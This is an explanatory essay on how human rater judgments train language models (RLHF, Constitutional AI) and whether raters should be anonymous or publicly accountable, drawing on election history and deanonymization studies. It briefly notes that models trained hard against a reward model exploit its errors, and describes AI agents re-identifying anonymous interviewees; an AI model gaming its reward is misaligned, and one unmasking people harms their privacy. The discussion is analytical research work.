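# Anonymous and accountable human feedback for training AI values

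## How human judgments train a model, and what raters can be exposed to

A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. This makes it fluent and gives it a good deal of knowledge, but doesn't determine how it should respond to someone who wants medical advice, a political opinion or help with a crime. Developers settle that in later training, partly by relying on human judgment. Some people compare answers and mark the better one, while others write principles for the model to follow. Either way, the views of a fairly small group shape how the model treats everyone who uses it.

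There are three broad views about how people should give the judgments used to train AI. They could answer alone and anonymously, so that nobody's approval is at stake. They could answer publicly and stand behind what they say. Or they could hear the facts and discuss the question before answering. Few writers have argued about AI training in these terms, and much of the relevant thinking comes from political theory and survey research. Applying it requires knowing what these people do and who can see them do it. Here, "rater" means anyone whose judgments of answers or principles go into training, including those that papers call annotators, labellers or crowdworkers.

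### Training on preferences

The first way human judgments train a model is through comparisons. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was trained. OpenAI first hired contractors to write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, then trained its existing GPT-3 model to imitate those answers.

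Next, a rater saw one prompt with four to nine answers from the models and ranked the answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36. These records of which answer the rater preferred are called preference data. OpenAI collected them on about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score.

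The link between scores and choices is a formula from the statistics of paired contests, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of answers A and B, and P is the probability that a rater prefers A. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and P is 1/1.37, or about 73 percent. P depends only on the gap, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same result.

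With these scores, the reward model receives a penalty of 0.31 (the negative logarithm of 0.73) for a record in which the rater chose A, and 1.31 for one in which the rater chose B. The training program keeps adjusting the scores to lower the average penalty. If raters pick A in 73 of 100 comparisons of this kind, the gap of 1 is already right. If they pick A 90 times, the gap widens to about 2.2. The formula doesn't account for why a rater chose A, so a careful judgment and a guess at what the employer wants produce the same record. Anything that influences the raters' choices therefore influences the scores too.

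Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checked the formula against raters' real choices in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The score gaps predicted those choices very well when the reward model had trained only on comparisons about helpfulness, but the predictions were slightly under-confident when it had also trained on comparisons about harm.

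The last step trains the language model itself. It writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this, with no human labels. A language model trained too hard against a reward model can learn to exploit its errors, so OpenAI also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant, β, times the logarithm of how much more likely the new model is to give an answer than the starting model. An answer that has become twice as likely loses 0.69β points.

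The reward model therefore stands in for the raters in many cases that no rater saw. To test how well it generalised to new raters, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6 percent of the choices of raters outside the training set, compared with 72.4 percent for raters inside it. Raters agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so there was little room for better prediction. However, to limit costs, OpenAI had only one rater judge most comparisons, so it usually had no second opinion on the same pair.

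Only a small part of this work involved values directly. In the reward model's training set, about 1 percent of prompts asked for a moral judgment, about 8 percent asked for opinionated content and about 7 percent contained sensitive material. A rater's anonymity probably matters little when the task is to judge a summary of a news article. But values also enter through the instructions given to raters. OpenAI told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the model hedged on easy questions. For example, it replied that there was no way to accurately predict what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin.

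Many developers have since simplified the training process. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents on six families of models and found that several later ones use direct preference optimisation. This method still relies on people choosing between two answers, but it trains the language model directly on those choices, without a separate reward model.

### Training on a constitution

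Anthropic was dissatisfied with this route for two reasons. First, its crowdworkers had tended to reward evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting model often refused to discuss anything controversial. Second, nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and say what they mean as a whole, even when the company publishes them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced all the comparisons about harm with a short written list of principles, called a constitution.

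The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful receives a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer. In one example, the prompt asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model names an app to use. The training program then prompts the model to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and then to rewrite the answer accordingly. In the new version, the model calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. Each prompt goes through four rounds of critique and revision, and each round uses one of 16 principles chosen at random. The researchers then train a fresh model on the revised answers.

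In the second stage, AI comparisons replace human ones. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a feedback model receives both in a multiple-choice question, along with one principle, again drawn from a set of 16. One of these principles is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model's probabilities for the two answers become the label, so a label can record a 70 to 30 preference where a human comparison would record only a winner. Training a reward model and then reinforcement learning follow as described above. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 AI-made comparisons about harm and 135,296 human ones about helpfulness.

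Crowdworkers still wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, supplied every comparison about helpfulness, and judged the finished models in more than 18,000 further comparisons. But the only human input on what counts as harm was now the principles, which the researchers chose themselves in what they admit was an ad hoc way. They thought a larger set of stakeholders should choose the principles again. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes a later variant, Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group chooses them.

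The difference between the two routes matters for accountability because rating requires far more individual judgments than writing principles. Anthropic's 2022 preference data held about 160,000 comparisons, and a few dozen people produced most of them, so each made thousands of choices, too many to defend one by one. A principle is a single sentence, so its author can sign it, give reasons for it and hear objections to it, and a group can spend an afternoon on its wording. Requiring reasons would bring rating work nearly to a halt, but it might add little work for people who write a constitution.

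Developers now use both routes together. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes both training toward the values in the company's constitution and workers who select preferred answers. It is hard to tell from outside how much each contributes, and Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

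### Three kinds of exposure

The distinction between anonymous and accountable feedback combines three separate choices about procedure: who can link a judgment to the person who made it, whether that person must give reasons, and whether people talk to each other before they judge.

Whether a rating can be linked to a person depends on the audience. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small paid tasks, is unknown to the public, pseudonymous to the company that posts the task, and known by name to Amazon, which handles the pay. The company sees an account number, which is a lasting alias with a record attached. Calling this worker "anonymous" is misleading without saying to whom. In a small group, even anonymous answers can reveal who gave them. OpenAI sent its InstructGPT raters a voluntary, anonymous survey about themselves, and 19 of about 40 replied.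 According to Chalkidis, about 5 percent of those who replied described their gender as non-binary or other. That is one person out of 19, and anyone who knew the team might have guessed who.

People are accountable, as the term is used here, when they expect to have to explain a judgment to someone who may approve or disapprove. Identifying them does not by itself create that expectation. OpenAI knew who InstructGPT's raters were. They scored each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for such things as harmful advice or the expression of a moral judgment, but none of the items OpenAI lists required a justification. Many academic journals, by contrast, require reviewers to write pages of reasons but hide their names from the author.

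Any of these arrangements can include discussion. Jurors, for example, may talk for days and then deliver a verdict without explaining it. The table below compares two kinds of AI rating with some older procedures.

| Procedure | Who can link the judgment to a person | Reasons required | Discussion first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | Nobody | No | Not required |
| Rating by Anthropic's regular crowdworkers, 2022 | The developer | No | On hard cases, as they came up |
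| Rating by InstructGPT's contractors, 2022 | The developer | No | Questions to researchers only, as far as OpenAI reports |
| Journal review by unnamed reviewers | The editor | Yes | No |
| Roll-call vote in a parliament | The public | No | Yes |

The three can't be separated completely. Anyone who speaks in a discussion shows their leanings to the others in the room, even if the vote that follows is secret, and a written reason can reveal its author through style or details of personal experience. A designer can still set each of the three separately, which is worth doing because an argument for one is often not an argument for the others. For example, someone who wants raters to think harder might ask them for reasons without attaching their names.

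Ordinary users also supply judgments. Lambert describes chat applications that show a user two answers and ask for a choice, or offer thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The user doesn't have to give a reason and doesn't discuss the judgment with anyone. Whether the company can link the click to a person depends on its login and record-keeping practices, and the user may know very little about these.

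### Where paid raters stand

The public cannot tell which paid rater made which choice, but the employer usually can. The employer may also check the work against reference answers and stop sending tasks to raters who do badly. Paid raters are therefore least anonymous to their employer, the audience that matters most to them.

To train InstructGPT, for example, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, and Scale AI, a data company. Before hiring them, it had candidates flag sensitive text and rank answers, with a soft cut-off of 75 percent agreement with its own researchers' labels. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which researchers marked out of 7, with a soft cut-off of 6. The researchers chose from anonymised results, which protects candidates against favouritism but not against rejection for disagreeing with the researchers.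 Once work began, raters could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model reflects the researchers' own preferences as well as those of the raters, who were influenced by the instructions, the setting of a paid job and the employer's identity. *WebGPT* (2021), an earlier OpenAI paper on a model that answers questions with the help of a web browser, describes much the same checks. Raters went through a paid trial of a few hours with manual checks, and the researchers completed about 100 comparison tasks themselves before giving them to every rater. The five busiest contractors supplied about half the data.

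Anthropic took a looser approach in the same period. Bai and colleagues gave regular tasks to about 30 "select" workers, half from Upwork and half from MTurk. These workers were in daily contact with the researchers on the chat service Slack, where the group also discussed difficult cases. A second group from MTurk worked less regularly, mostly trying to provoke the model into bad behaviour, and Bai and colleagues mention no such channel for them. The instructions for that task told workers that the project was confidential and that they should not share details, so they could not have defended their choices publicly.

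Anthropic screened its crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing, not by measuring how often they agreed with its researchers. It guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well. It banned a small number of workers for very poor data. The researchers later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time.

Companies usually check raters by slipping a small set of prepared "golden" labels into everyone's work and scoring people against them. Bai and colleagues avoided stricter checks partly because they found this method hard to adapt to open-ended conversation. When they had workers review one another's comparisons, people who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the choice between answers was harder there. Dismissing people on such scores would have removed some of the raters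 who took on the hardest questions.

The problem is worse for questions of value, because the golden label for a moral dilemma is the opinion of whoever wrote it, not a right answer like the label for a sum. A rater who wants to keep the job has reason to learn that opinion and repeat it. Whether this is a fault depends on what raters are for. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the developer's judgment, raters who supply independent evidence, and raters who hold some authority of their own. Matching the developer is clearly the goal only for the first group.

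All of this describes 2021 and 2022, and present practice is much harder to see. Chalkidis graded the documents on each model for how much they disclosed, and found that early projects gave detailed accounts of hiring, screening and training raters, while later ones offered little or nothing. In the documents surveyed, which run to GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI has given no further information on its raters since InstructGPT. Anthropic still says, in July 2026, that it engages workers through data work platforms to select preferred answers, evaluate safety and attack its models. It commits to working only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and safe workplaces. Its section on these workers does not explain how anyone identifies them, checks their answers or dismisses them.

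Lambert describes how a developer typically buys preference data from a vendor. The two agree on long, detailed instructions, and the data arrives in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. Buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. Buying through a vendor probably changes who holds power over the rater, since the vendor manages the workforce and presumably decides who stays, while the developer can reject a batch and may never learn who produced it. A rater could therefore be anonymous to the developer but closely watched by the vendor. This is an inference from how the contracts work, and the arrangements surely vary.

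*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites well-documented strain in content moderation and related data work, including precarious contracts and pressure to keep working while distressed. It cautions that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited, and it leaves open whether similar conditions have affected the labels.

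## The case for anonymous raters

Supporters of anonymity argue that people judge more honestly when nobody can reward or punish them for their choices. They can also argue that people who answer alone make independent mistakes, which partly cancel out in an average. The fullest versions of these arguments come from economics, survey statistics and the history of elections, rather than from AI.

### The secret ballot

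Until 1872, voters in British parliamentary elections declared their choices openly, so a landlord or employer could find out how a tenant or worker had voted. The Australian colony of Victoria had introduced secret voting in 1856, using government-printed ballot papers that listed the candidates. Britain followed with the Ballot Act of 1872. The philosopher John Stuart Mill opposed the secret ballot because he thought voters hold their power in trust for others and should answer for how they use it.

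Secret ballots protect against bribery as well as threats. Someone who buys a vote wants to know that they got it, and a voter who marks a paper alone in a booth can't prove which way they voted. Secrecy has to be compulsory, though. If voters could choose to show their papers, an employer could ask to see them and draw conclusions from a refusal. Likewise, if raters could choose whether to sign their judgments, leaving one unsigned on a sensitive question might look suspicious. An outside group that paid raters to push a model towards its views would also want proof that they had done so, and signed judgments could provide it.

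The first British parliamentary election under the new law, a by-election at Pontefract in August 1872, suggests some caution about expecting secrecy to change results. Hugh Childers, the sitting Liberal, won again, so the vote did not reveal the very different loyalties that people had thought it might, although there was less disorder than at previous elections. Secrecy changes a result only where pressure was changing votes, and a single by-election is weak evidence of how common that was.

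Election officials count every valid ballot, however little thought went into it, but a company that pays raters by the hour also has to find out who is clicking at random. To do that, it needs a record of each rater's answers.

### How public agreement can hide private dissent

The economist Timur Kuran developed the candour argument most fully. In a 1987 article he coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived public pressure, and expanded the idea in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Kuran distinguishes public opinion, the preferences people express, from private opinion, the preferences they hold.

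His account begins with one person who has to state a view publicly. That person cares about the outcome, how others will react, and the discomfort of saying something they don't believe. In a large group, one answer hardly affects the outcome, so what they say depends mostly on the other two concerns. Some people will dissent alone, while others wait until someone else does. Everyone who conforms makes the majority look larger, which increases the pressure on the rest.

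Suppose ten people all privately dislike a chatbot that refuses to discuss their government. One of them will say so whatever the others do. Two will say so once two others have, and the remaining seven need three others, four others, and so on up to nine. Only the first person speaks, so in a survey with names attached, the other nine say they support refusing. Now suppose that one of the people who needed two others becomes willing to speak after just one. There are then two speakers, which is enough to bring in a third, then a fourth, until all ten object. Public support for refusing falls from 90 percent to zero, although nobody has changed their mind about the chatbot. Kuran used this kind of reasoning to explain why governments that look secure can collapse suddenly.

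A reward model trained on the original nine-to-one answers would have learned a score gap of about 2.2 in favour of refusals that none of the ten wanted. Collecting more named judgments from the same community wouldn't help, because the errors are all in the same direction. Checking whether raters agree would make things worse, since the developer would take the near-unanimity as a sign of good data.

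Kuran adds that people who hide a preference usually hide the knowledge behind it too. A rater who pretends to approve of a refusal is unlikely to mention a time they needed the information it withheld. Raters' written reasons could therefore mislead in the same direction as their choices.

In Kuran's account, people respond to the pressure they perceive, which may be partly imaginary. A promise of anonymity therefore helps only if raters believe it.

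### Minorities and posturing

Some people have much more to lose than others by answering under their own names. A rater who shares the views of their employer, neighbours and government risks little. A gay rater in a country that criminalises homosexuality could face prison, and an atheist in a devout town could lose friends or work. Such raters might give the safe answer or not take part at all.

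An experiment in *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of the harm their absence could do. The researchers had collected ratings of 21 language models from almost 1,400 people. They repeatedly drew samples of 100 American participants, used each sample's ratings to pick a model, and calculated how other groups had rated that model. When the samples included only white participants, average ratings across all the American participants held up well, but non-white participants were worse off. The experiment tested the effects of excluding people rather than the effects of fear, and it chose among finished models instead of training a new one. Still, it shows how a good average can hide the effect of losing a minority's judgments.

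Anonymity also removes the reward for posturing, because raters can't impress anyone with a choice that nobody can trace to them. In front of an audience, a person comparing two answers about immigration might pick the harsher one to seem tough or the gentler one to seem kind. Experiments on social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others will view favourably, measure how much this matters.

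Private answers can still be insincere for other reasons. Kirk and colleagues could not rule out that some participants favoured a badly behaved model because it was more entertaining to talk to. Sincere answers can also be objectionable. The researchers point out that a representative sample of Victorian Britain would have approved answers on race and homosexuality that many people in the UK now find unacceptable. A developer can learn what people want from candid answers, but someone still has to decide whether the model should provide it.

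### Independent errors

The argument from independence supports having raters answer alone, which they can do under their own names. Anonymous raters who answer together in a chat room would not be independent.

Suppose each person's judgment contains a random error with variance σ², the average squared size of the error. If n people judge independently, the average of their judgments has variance σ²/n. Now put them in groups of m, where any two members' errors have correlation c, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Each person's error now overlaps with those of m − 1 others, so the variance of the overall average rises to σ²(1 + (m − 1)c)/n. The effective number, N, is the number of independent people who would give the same precision. Setting σ²/N equal to the new variance gives:

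N = n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

With 100 people in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, and N is about 36. On a question that divides people evenly, the standard error of the result rises from 5 percentage points to 8.4. The organiser would need 280 people in such groups to match 100 who answered alone.

| How 100 people answer | Correlation within groups | Effective number |
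|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 100 |
| In pairs | 0.2 | 83 |
| In groups of ten | 0.05 | 69 |
| In groups of ten | 0.2 | 36 |
| In groups of ten | 0.5 | 18 |
| In one group of 100 | 0.2 | 5 |

The bottom row resembles a public comment thread in which everyone can read everyone else's comments. N cannot exceed 1/c, which is 5 here, no matter how many people join a single group.

The calculation assumes that groups are the same size, that their members are equally reliable, and that errors in different groups are unrelated. The last assumption is doubtful even for people who work alone, because they may have read the same instructions and news. If shared influences gave the errors of every pair of raters a correlation of 0.05, no number of raters could count for more than 20 independent ones.

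A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes discussion leaves each person's error unchanged, when it might reduce it. In the example of groups of ten, discussion would leave the group's accuracy unchanged if it cut the variance of individual errors by about 64 percent, making the typical error about 40 percent smaller.

Discussion could also correct a mistake that everyone shares, which averaging can't do. Suppose random errors have a typical size of 1, and everyone also misjudges by 0.3 in the same direction. The average of 100 solitary judgments then has an expected squared error of 0.3² + 1/100, or 0.10. The groups count as only 36 people, but if discussion reduces the shared mistake to 0.1 and leaves the random errors as large as before, their expected squared error is 0.1² + 1/36, or about 0.04. They would do worse if discussion strengthened the shared mistake, and experiments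 on social influence test which of these happens.

It also isn't obvious what counts as an error on a question of value. If the aim is to record what people think now, a sincere private answer can't be wrong in the way a guess about a fact can. Discussion would then change the opinions being measured, and the effective number would reflect only how precisely the organiser had measured the new ones.

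### Private judgment in practice

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) describes a large attempt to collect judgments of this kind. The dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters chose the answer they preferred from a set of four. They were told to use only their own opinions: "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." They were also told to avoid being influenced by social media trends or news articles, and to leave out names, addresses and other identifying details. The stated goal was data that "cannot be traced back to any individual".

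At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset shows how much individuals disagree about the same answers. However, the researchers had an AI model write these shared prompts and told it to avoid politics, hate speech, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. Raters could raise such subjects in prompts they wrote themselves, but those prompts don't have the same planned overlap between raters, so the dataset measures disagreement best on the subjects where people have the least reason to hide their views.

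There are also fewer independent opinions than comparisons, because each rater made about 65 comparisons on average. If personal habits, such as favouring long answers, produced a correlation of 0.2 among each rater's comparisons, the 233,319 comparisons would carry only as much information as about 17,000 independent ones.

These raters were not anonymous to the data-labelling company that hired them. They had to explain their choices in writing throughout a training phase and for 28 percent of their judgments afterwards. Auditors graded samples of these explanations, and the organisers removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. In that sense the raters were accountable to the company, but the checks Zhang and colleagues describe assessed effort and quality, not whether raters held the right opinions.

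An attention test can catch careless raters without penalising dissent. Only one of the four answers in the test had anything to do with the prompt. A rater might see a request for a school science essay, followed by one essay, a recipe, a joke and a message about booking a cruise. Nobody's moral views would lead them to choose the recipe, so the test avoids the problem with golden labels on questions of value. But raters had to write their explanations in English so that the vendor could audit them, which shut out people who didn't know the language.

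PRISM, the dataset that Kirk and colleagues built, gives much more information about each rater. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and 1,396 of them held 8,011 conversations with the models. To know whose values each rating reflected, the researchers linked it to a numbered profile of the rater. The profile includes age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, marital status, employment, countries of birth and residence, and a short description of the person's values in their own words.

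The consent form told participants that the researchers would publish this material without names, but that their demographic details and written answers could still identify them. Participants could decline to answer any demographic question and had 14 days to withdraw their data. Software searched the text for phone numbers and email addresses and flagged 167 passages written by participants. The researchers checked these passages and found no personal information. The terms of use forbid attempts to identify participants.

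### Does the promise of privacy hold?

Someone can be identified from an unnamed profile only if the combination of details in it is unusual and outside information links that combination to a name. Common details can form an unusual combination. About 87 percent of Americans have a unique combination of postal code, gender and date of birth, according to an earlier estimate cited in *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026).

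PRISM's summary tables show how quickly its profiles become rare. Six age bands, the two most common genders, eight levels of education and four marital statuses make 384 combinations, more than the 340 participants who lived in the UK. Many of these participants share the more common combinations, but religion, ethnicity and employment divide them further. The groups outside the UK and US are much smaller. Twenty-three countries were each the birthplace of only one participant. One participant lived in Iceland, where Prolific had just 16 fluent English speakers in its pool. A friend who knew that this person worked on Prolific might recognise the profile from an age and a gender, though the country alone doesn't reveal a name. Community Alignment has the same weakness. Only one of its 1,192 Indian raters is listed as "other" for gender.

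Raters' written text can also identify them, and this risk has grown since PRISM's participants consented in late 2023. An investigator once needed hours to search the web for one person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) found that an AI agent could identify pseudonymous Hacker News users with high precision. They concluded that people who write under an alias are no longer protected by the difficulty of searching for them.

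Several researchers have tested whether people can be identified from 1,250 interviews about AI and work that Anthropic published without names. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Li used an AI agent with web search to match scientists' descriptions of their projects to published papers, and identified 6 of 24 interviewees. Li criticised the consent wording for stressing the study's benefits and playing down this risk. Wen and Li later searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53 matches, including cases where the search narrowed the interviewee down to a few people.

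Nobody knows the true identities behind most of those interviews, so Wen and Li also created 822 artificial ones from public information about real people. The five best AI systems named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of them. The rate for ordinary raters is probably far lower, because everyone in the test had a public web page and had revealed their identity on Reddit. But masking the names of people, places and organisations did little to help. In a sample of transcripts that the systems could identify, at least one system still succeeded on 85.3 percent after masking. PRISM's software looked only for phone numbers and email addresses, so it would offer even less protection.

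None of these attacks targeted PRISM or Community Alignment. PRISM's opening prompts average only 13 words, compared with about 100 words for each answer in the artificial interviews, so an attacker has less text to search with. But PRISM includes demographic profiles, which the interviews lack.

The promise not to publish names appears to have held, but nobody can now guarantee that a published profile or piece of writing is untraceable. A ban on identifying people restrains honest researchers but not a hostile government or a curious relative. The deadline for withdrawing from PRISM passed in early January 2024, and removing someone's data from the official files later doesn't delete copies that others have already downloaded.

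These datasets also contain little information about the people who might need protection most. Eleven PRISM participants were born in China, Russia or Belarus, but no participant reported living in any of them. A rater living in one of those countries would need protection from the state as well as from the developer, and might reasonably doubt a foreign company's promise.

A developer can train a reward model on the prompts, the answers and the raters' choices without publishing a profile of each rater. The developer could keep profiles and written reasons separate, restrict who can see them, and publish only broad categories. This would make raters harder to identify, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the model treats small groups badly.

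## The case for raters who answer publicly

Raters' choices affect people who had no part in making them. If raters reward a chatbot for refusing questions about abortion, someone who needs an answer won't get one and can't find out who decided that or why. Supporters of public rating think people with this power owe others an explanation of how they use it. They also expect that being identified will discourage raters from prejudice and sabotage, and want outsiders to be able to trace a model's values to somebody's decision. Philosophers developed most of this reasoning in their work on elections.

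### Mill's argument for open voting

Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, defended open voting in 1861 with an argument in four steps:

1. A vote gives the voter power over other people.
2. Nobody has a moral right to power over others, so voters hold that power in trust.
3. A trustee has to act for the people the trust serves. Voters must therefore give their honest opinion of the public good, as jurors must give an honest verdict.
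4. The public has an interest in whether voters do this, and voters wrong the public if they don't. Voting should therefore normally take place "under the eye and criticism of the public".

Mill argued that if a vote were the voter's own property, nobody could object to the voter selling it. He accepted secret voting in private clubs, where members decide only whose company they want to keep. A user who picks the better of two answers for their own purposes is a little like a club member, at least if the choice affects nobody else. A paid rater is more like a voter in a public election, because the rater's choices shape a model for everyone.

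Mill thought openness would improve votes even if the people watching were ignorant or prejudiced. Many voters have both selfish and public-spirited preferences, and would want to admit only to the second kind. Anyone who expects questions also has to work out beforehand what to say. Mill thought this was especially valuable for dissenters, because it "obliges them to have sure ground of their own". Kuran's account of public conformity suggests that many dissenters would keep quiet, and experiments on accountability help to show when Mill is right and when Kuran is.

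The part of Mill's argument that fits AI best concerns people who couldn't vote. Parliament might have to decide whether married women could own property, and Mill asked whether a man's wife and daughters weren't entitled to know how he voted. Most chatbot users are in a similar position, because they live with the raters' choices but have no say in them.

Mill made an exception for voters who depended on a landlord or employer who could punish them. He thought secrecy might then be the smaller evil, though he believed this danger was fading in England. Paid raters now work under almost the reverse of the arrangement he wanted, since their employer watches them but the public doesn't. On Mill's reasoning, it is most important to hide their answers from their employer.

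### Brennan and Pettit's argument from self-interest

In *Unveiling the Vote* (1990), Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit revived the case for open voting. Their argument assumes that people are mostly rational and care mainly about money and social acceptance, so it does not depend on voters having a strong sense of duty. The paper begins with two ideals of voting. Under the preference ideal, people vote for the result they want, all things considered, and the count produces a compromise between their interests. Under the judgement ideal, they vote for what they think is best for everyone.

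Brennan and Pettit argued that no voting system can make a large electorate follow the preference ideal reliably, because a single vote almost never decides the result. They imagined a middle-class American who would be $12,000 better off if George Bush beat Michael Dukakis. If the chance of casting the deciding vote is 1 in 12,000, voting for Bush is worth only a dollar to them. If their friends admire concern for the poor, being able to say truthfully that they voted for Dukakis may easily be worth more. So even a secret vote may not reveal which result the voter wants.

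They thought the judgement ideal was more achievable, because voters' wish to be accepted could support it. Friends and colleagues who found out how someone voted might ask why. "It suits me" won't persuade people it doesn't suit, so the voter needs reasons that others can share. The easiest way to have such reasons is to vote for what one really thinks is best.

A voter could instead copy their friends' opinions or invent a public-spirited excuse. Brennan and Pettit replied that most people in a diverse society know others with conflicting views, who would notice if a voter's story kept changing. They added that friends often see through excuses. They conceded that social pressure might be harmful in a closed, uniform community.

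Brennan and Pettit proposed a modest form of open voting in which nobody would keep a list of names and votes. Each candidate might have a separate booth, and other people in the polling station could see which one a voter entered. They would not have let anyone choose secrecy, because people might do so out of laziness or shyness, and asking how someone voted would still be rude.

Some of this applies to raters. One comparison among tens of thousands barely changes a model, and the rater usually gets paid whichever answer they choose, so they have little reason not to answer on a whim. But a rater makes many comparisons, and together these can matter far more than a vote. Each of WebGPT's five busiest contractors, for example, supplied roughly 10 percent of the data. If the other raters split evenly on some question and one such contractor always chose the same side, that side would win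 55 percent of the comparisons, and a reward model would learn to score it about 0.2 higher.

### Bribes, threats and neighbours

Brennan and Pettit knew that open votes are easier to buy or coerce, but they thought bribery was a serious risk only in small electorates, because no party could afford to buy enough votes in a large one. They expected the law, public disapproval and rival powers such as unions to restrain employers and landlords from coercing voters. They admitted that secrecy might be necessary as a second best where armed or violent groups frightened voters, citing Northern Ireland.

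These replies are much weaker for raters. Someone who bribed WebGPT's five busiest contractors could have influenced half the data. A rater who finds work alone through an online marketplace may have no union to turn to. The design that keeps no list of votes is also hard to copy, because training a model requires a record of the choices. If a developer adds names to that record and publishes it, anyone can search it for years.

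Manin, in *Open Voting in General Elections*, argued that publishing votes would not really expose voters to scrutiny by the general public. People would look up their relatives, friends, colleagues and neighbours, who are no less selfish or malicious than the voter, rather than random strangers. Political candidates would also look, to check on their bribes and threats. Manin added that openness favours the rich, who have more to offer and more to threaten with. A named rater's choices might likewise interest employers, campaign groups or governments most.

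Lever (2007), in *Mill and the Secret Ballot*, objected to making citizens defend their votes to anyone who asks, even when no one is bribing or threatening them. Having to do so would expose them to public shame for an honest mistake, although one vote rarely does much harm. It would also favour people who are "thick-skinned, confident and socially advantaged", while others might stop voting. Lever was also puzzled by Mill's idea that the vote is a trust, because people usually hold trusts for those who can't act for themselves, and fellow voters can.

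Lever therefore defended secrecy for citizens but openness for legislators, who make binding decisions for others and each have much more power. On those grounds, a small group of raters looks more like a legislature than an electorate. Most users can't rate the answers used in training, so the idea that power is held in trust for others fits raters better than it fits voters in a democracy. But shame could still drive out timid or unpopular raters, however much power the group had.

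### Giving reasons without giving names

Swiss votes on citizenship support the demand for reasons. In 1990, according to Swissinfo, about 80 percent of Swiss communes let local citizens decide, by ballot or show of hands, whether foreign residents could become Swiss. Hainmueller and Hangartner (2011) compared referendum results with the official descriptions of applicants that voters had received. The share of "no" votes was about 40 percent higher for people from the former Yugoslavia and Turkey than for similar applicants from richer parts of northern and western Europe. Country of origin affected the result more than language skills, integration or economic position.

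In March 2000, voters in the commune of Emmen decided on 23 citizenship applications covering 56 people. Some rejected applicants went to court. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court (2003) found that they had been discriminated against because of their origin, and that the ballot-box decisions breached the duty to give reasons. The court also ruled against a demand for such votes in Zurich. According to the Migration Policy Institute, the judges objected that rejected applicants couldn't learn the voters' motives, and that the community couldn't solve this by supplying reasons afterwards.

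Swiss court rulings forced communes to transfer naturalisation decisions from voters to elected councils. Using data from 1,400 municipalities for 1991 to 2009, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2012) found that naturalisation rates rose by 60 percent after the change. They argued that voters had faced no consequences for arbitrary rejections, whereas councillors had to justify theirs formally. However, the change also replaced ordinary citizens with politicians, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. It provides even less evidence for publishing individual votes, because a council can explain a joint decision without disclosing how each member voted.

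The judges' objection to reasons supplied afterwards also applies to some AI methods. Coyne mentions Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model extracts principles from raters' choices. Such principles might predict the choices well even if the raters had quite different reasons.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares raters to judges, who also apply broad principles to particular cases. Courts have ways to explain and review these decisions, but preference data usually records only which answer the rater chose. To see how raters used their discretion, the researchers took 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and being helpful, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair followed each principle better. The pairs came from the part of Anthropic's 2022 data about harm and from another public dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

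The principles conflicted in about 15 to 20 percent of pairs, where somebody had to decide which mattered more. In other pairs, at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, but raters chose the other answer in 28.9 percent of these pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF.

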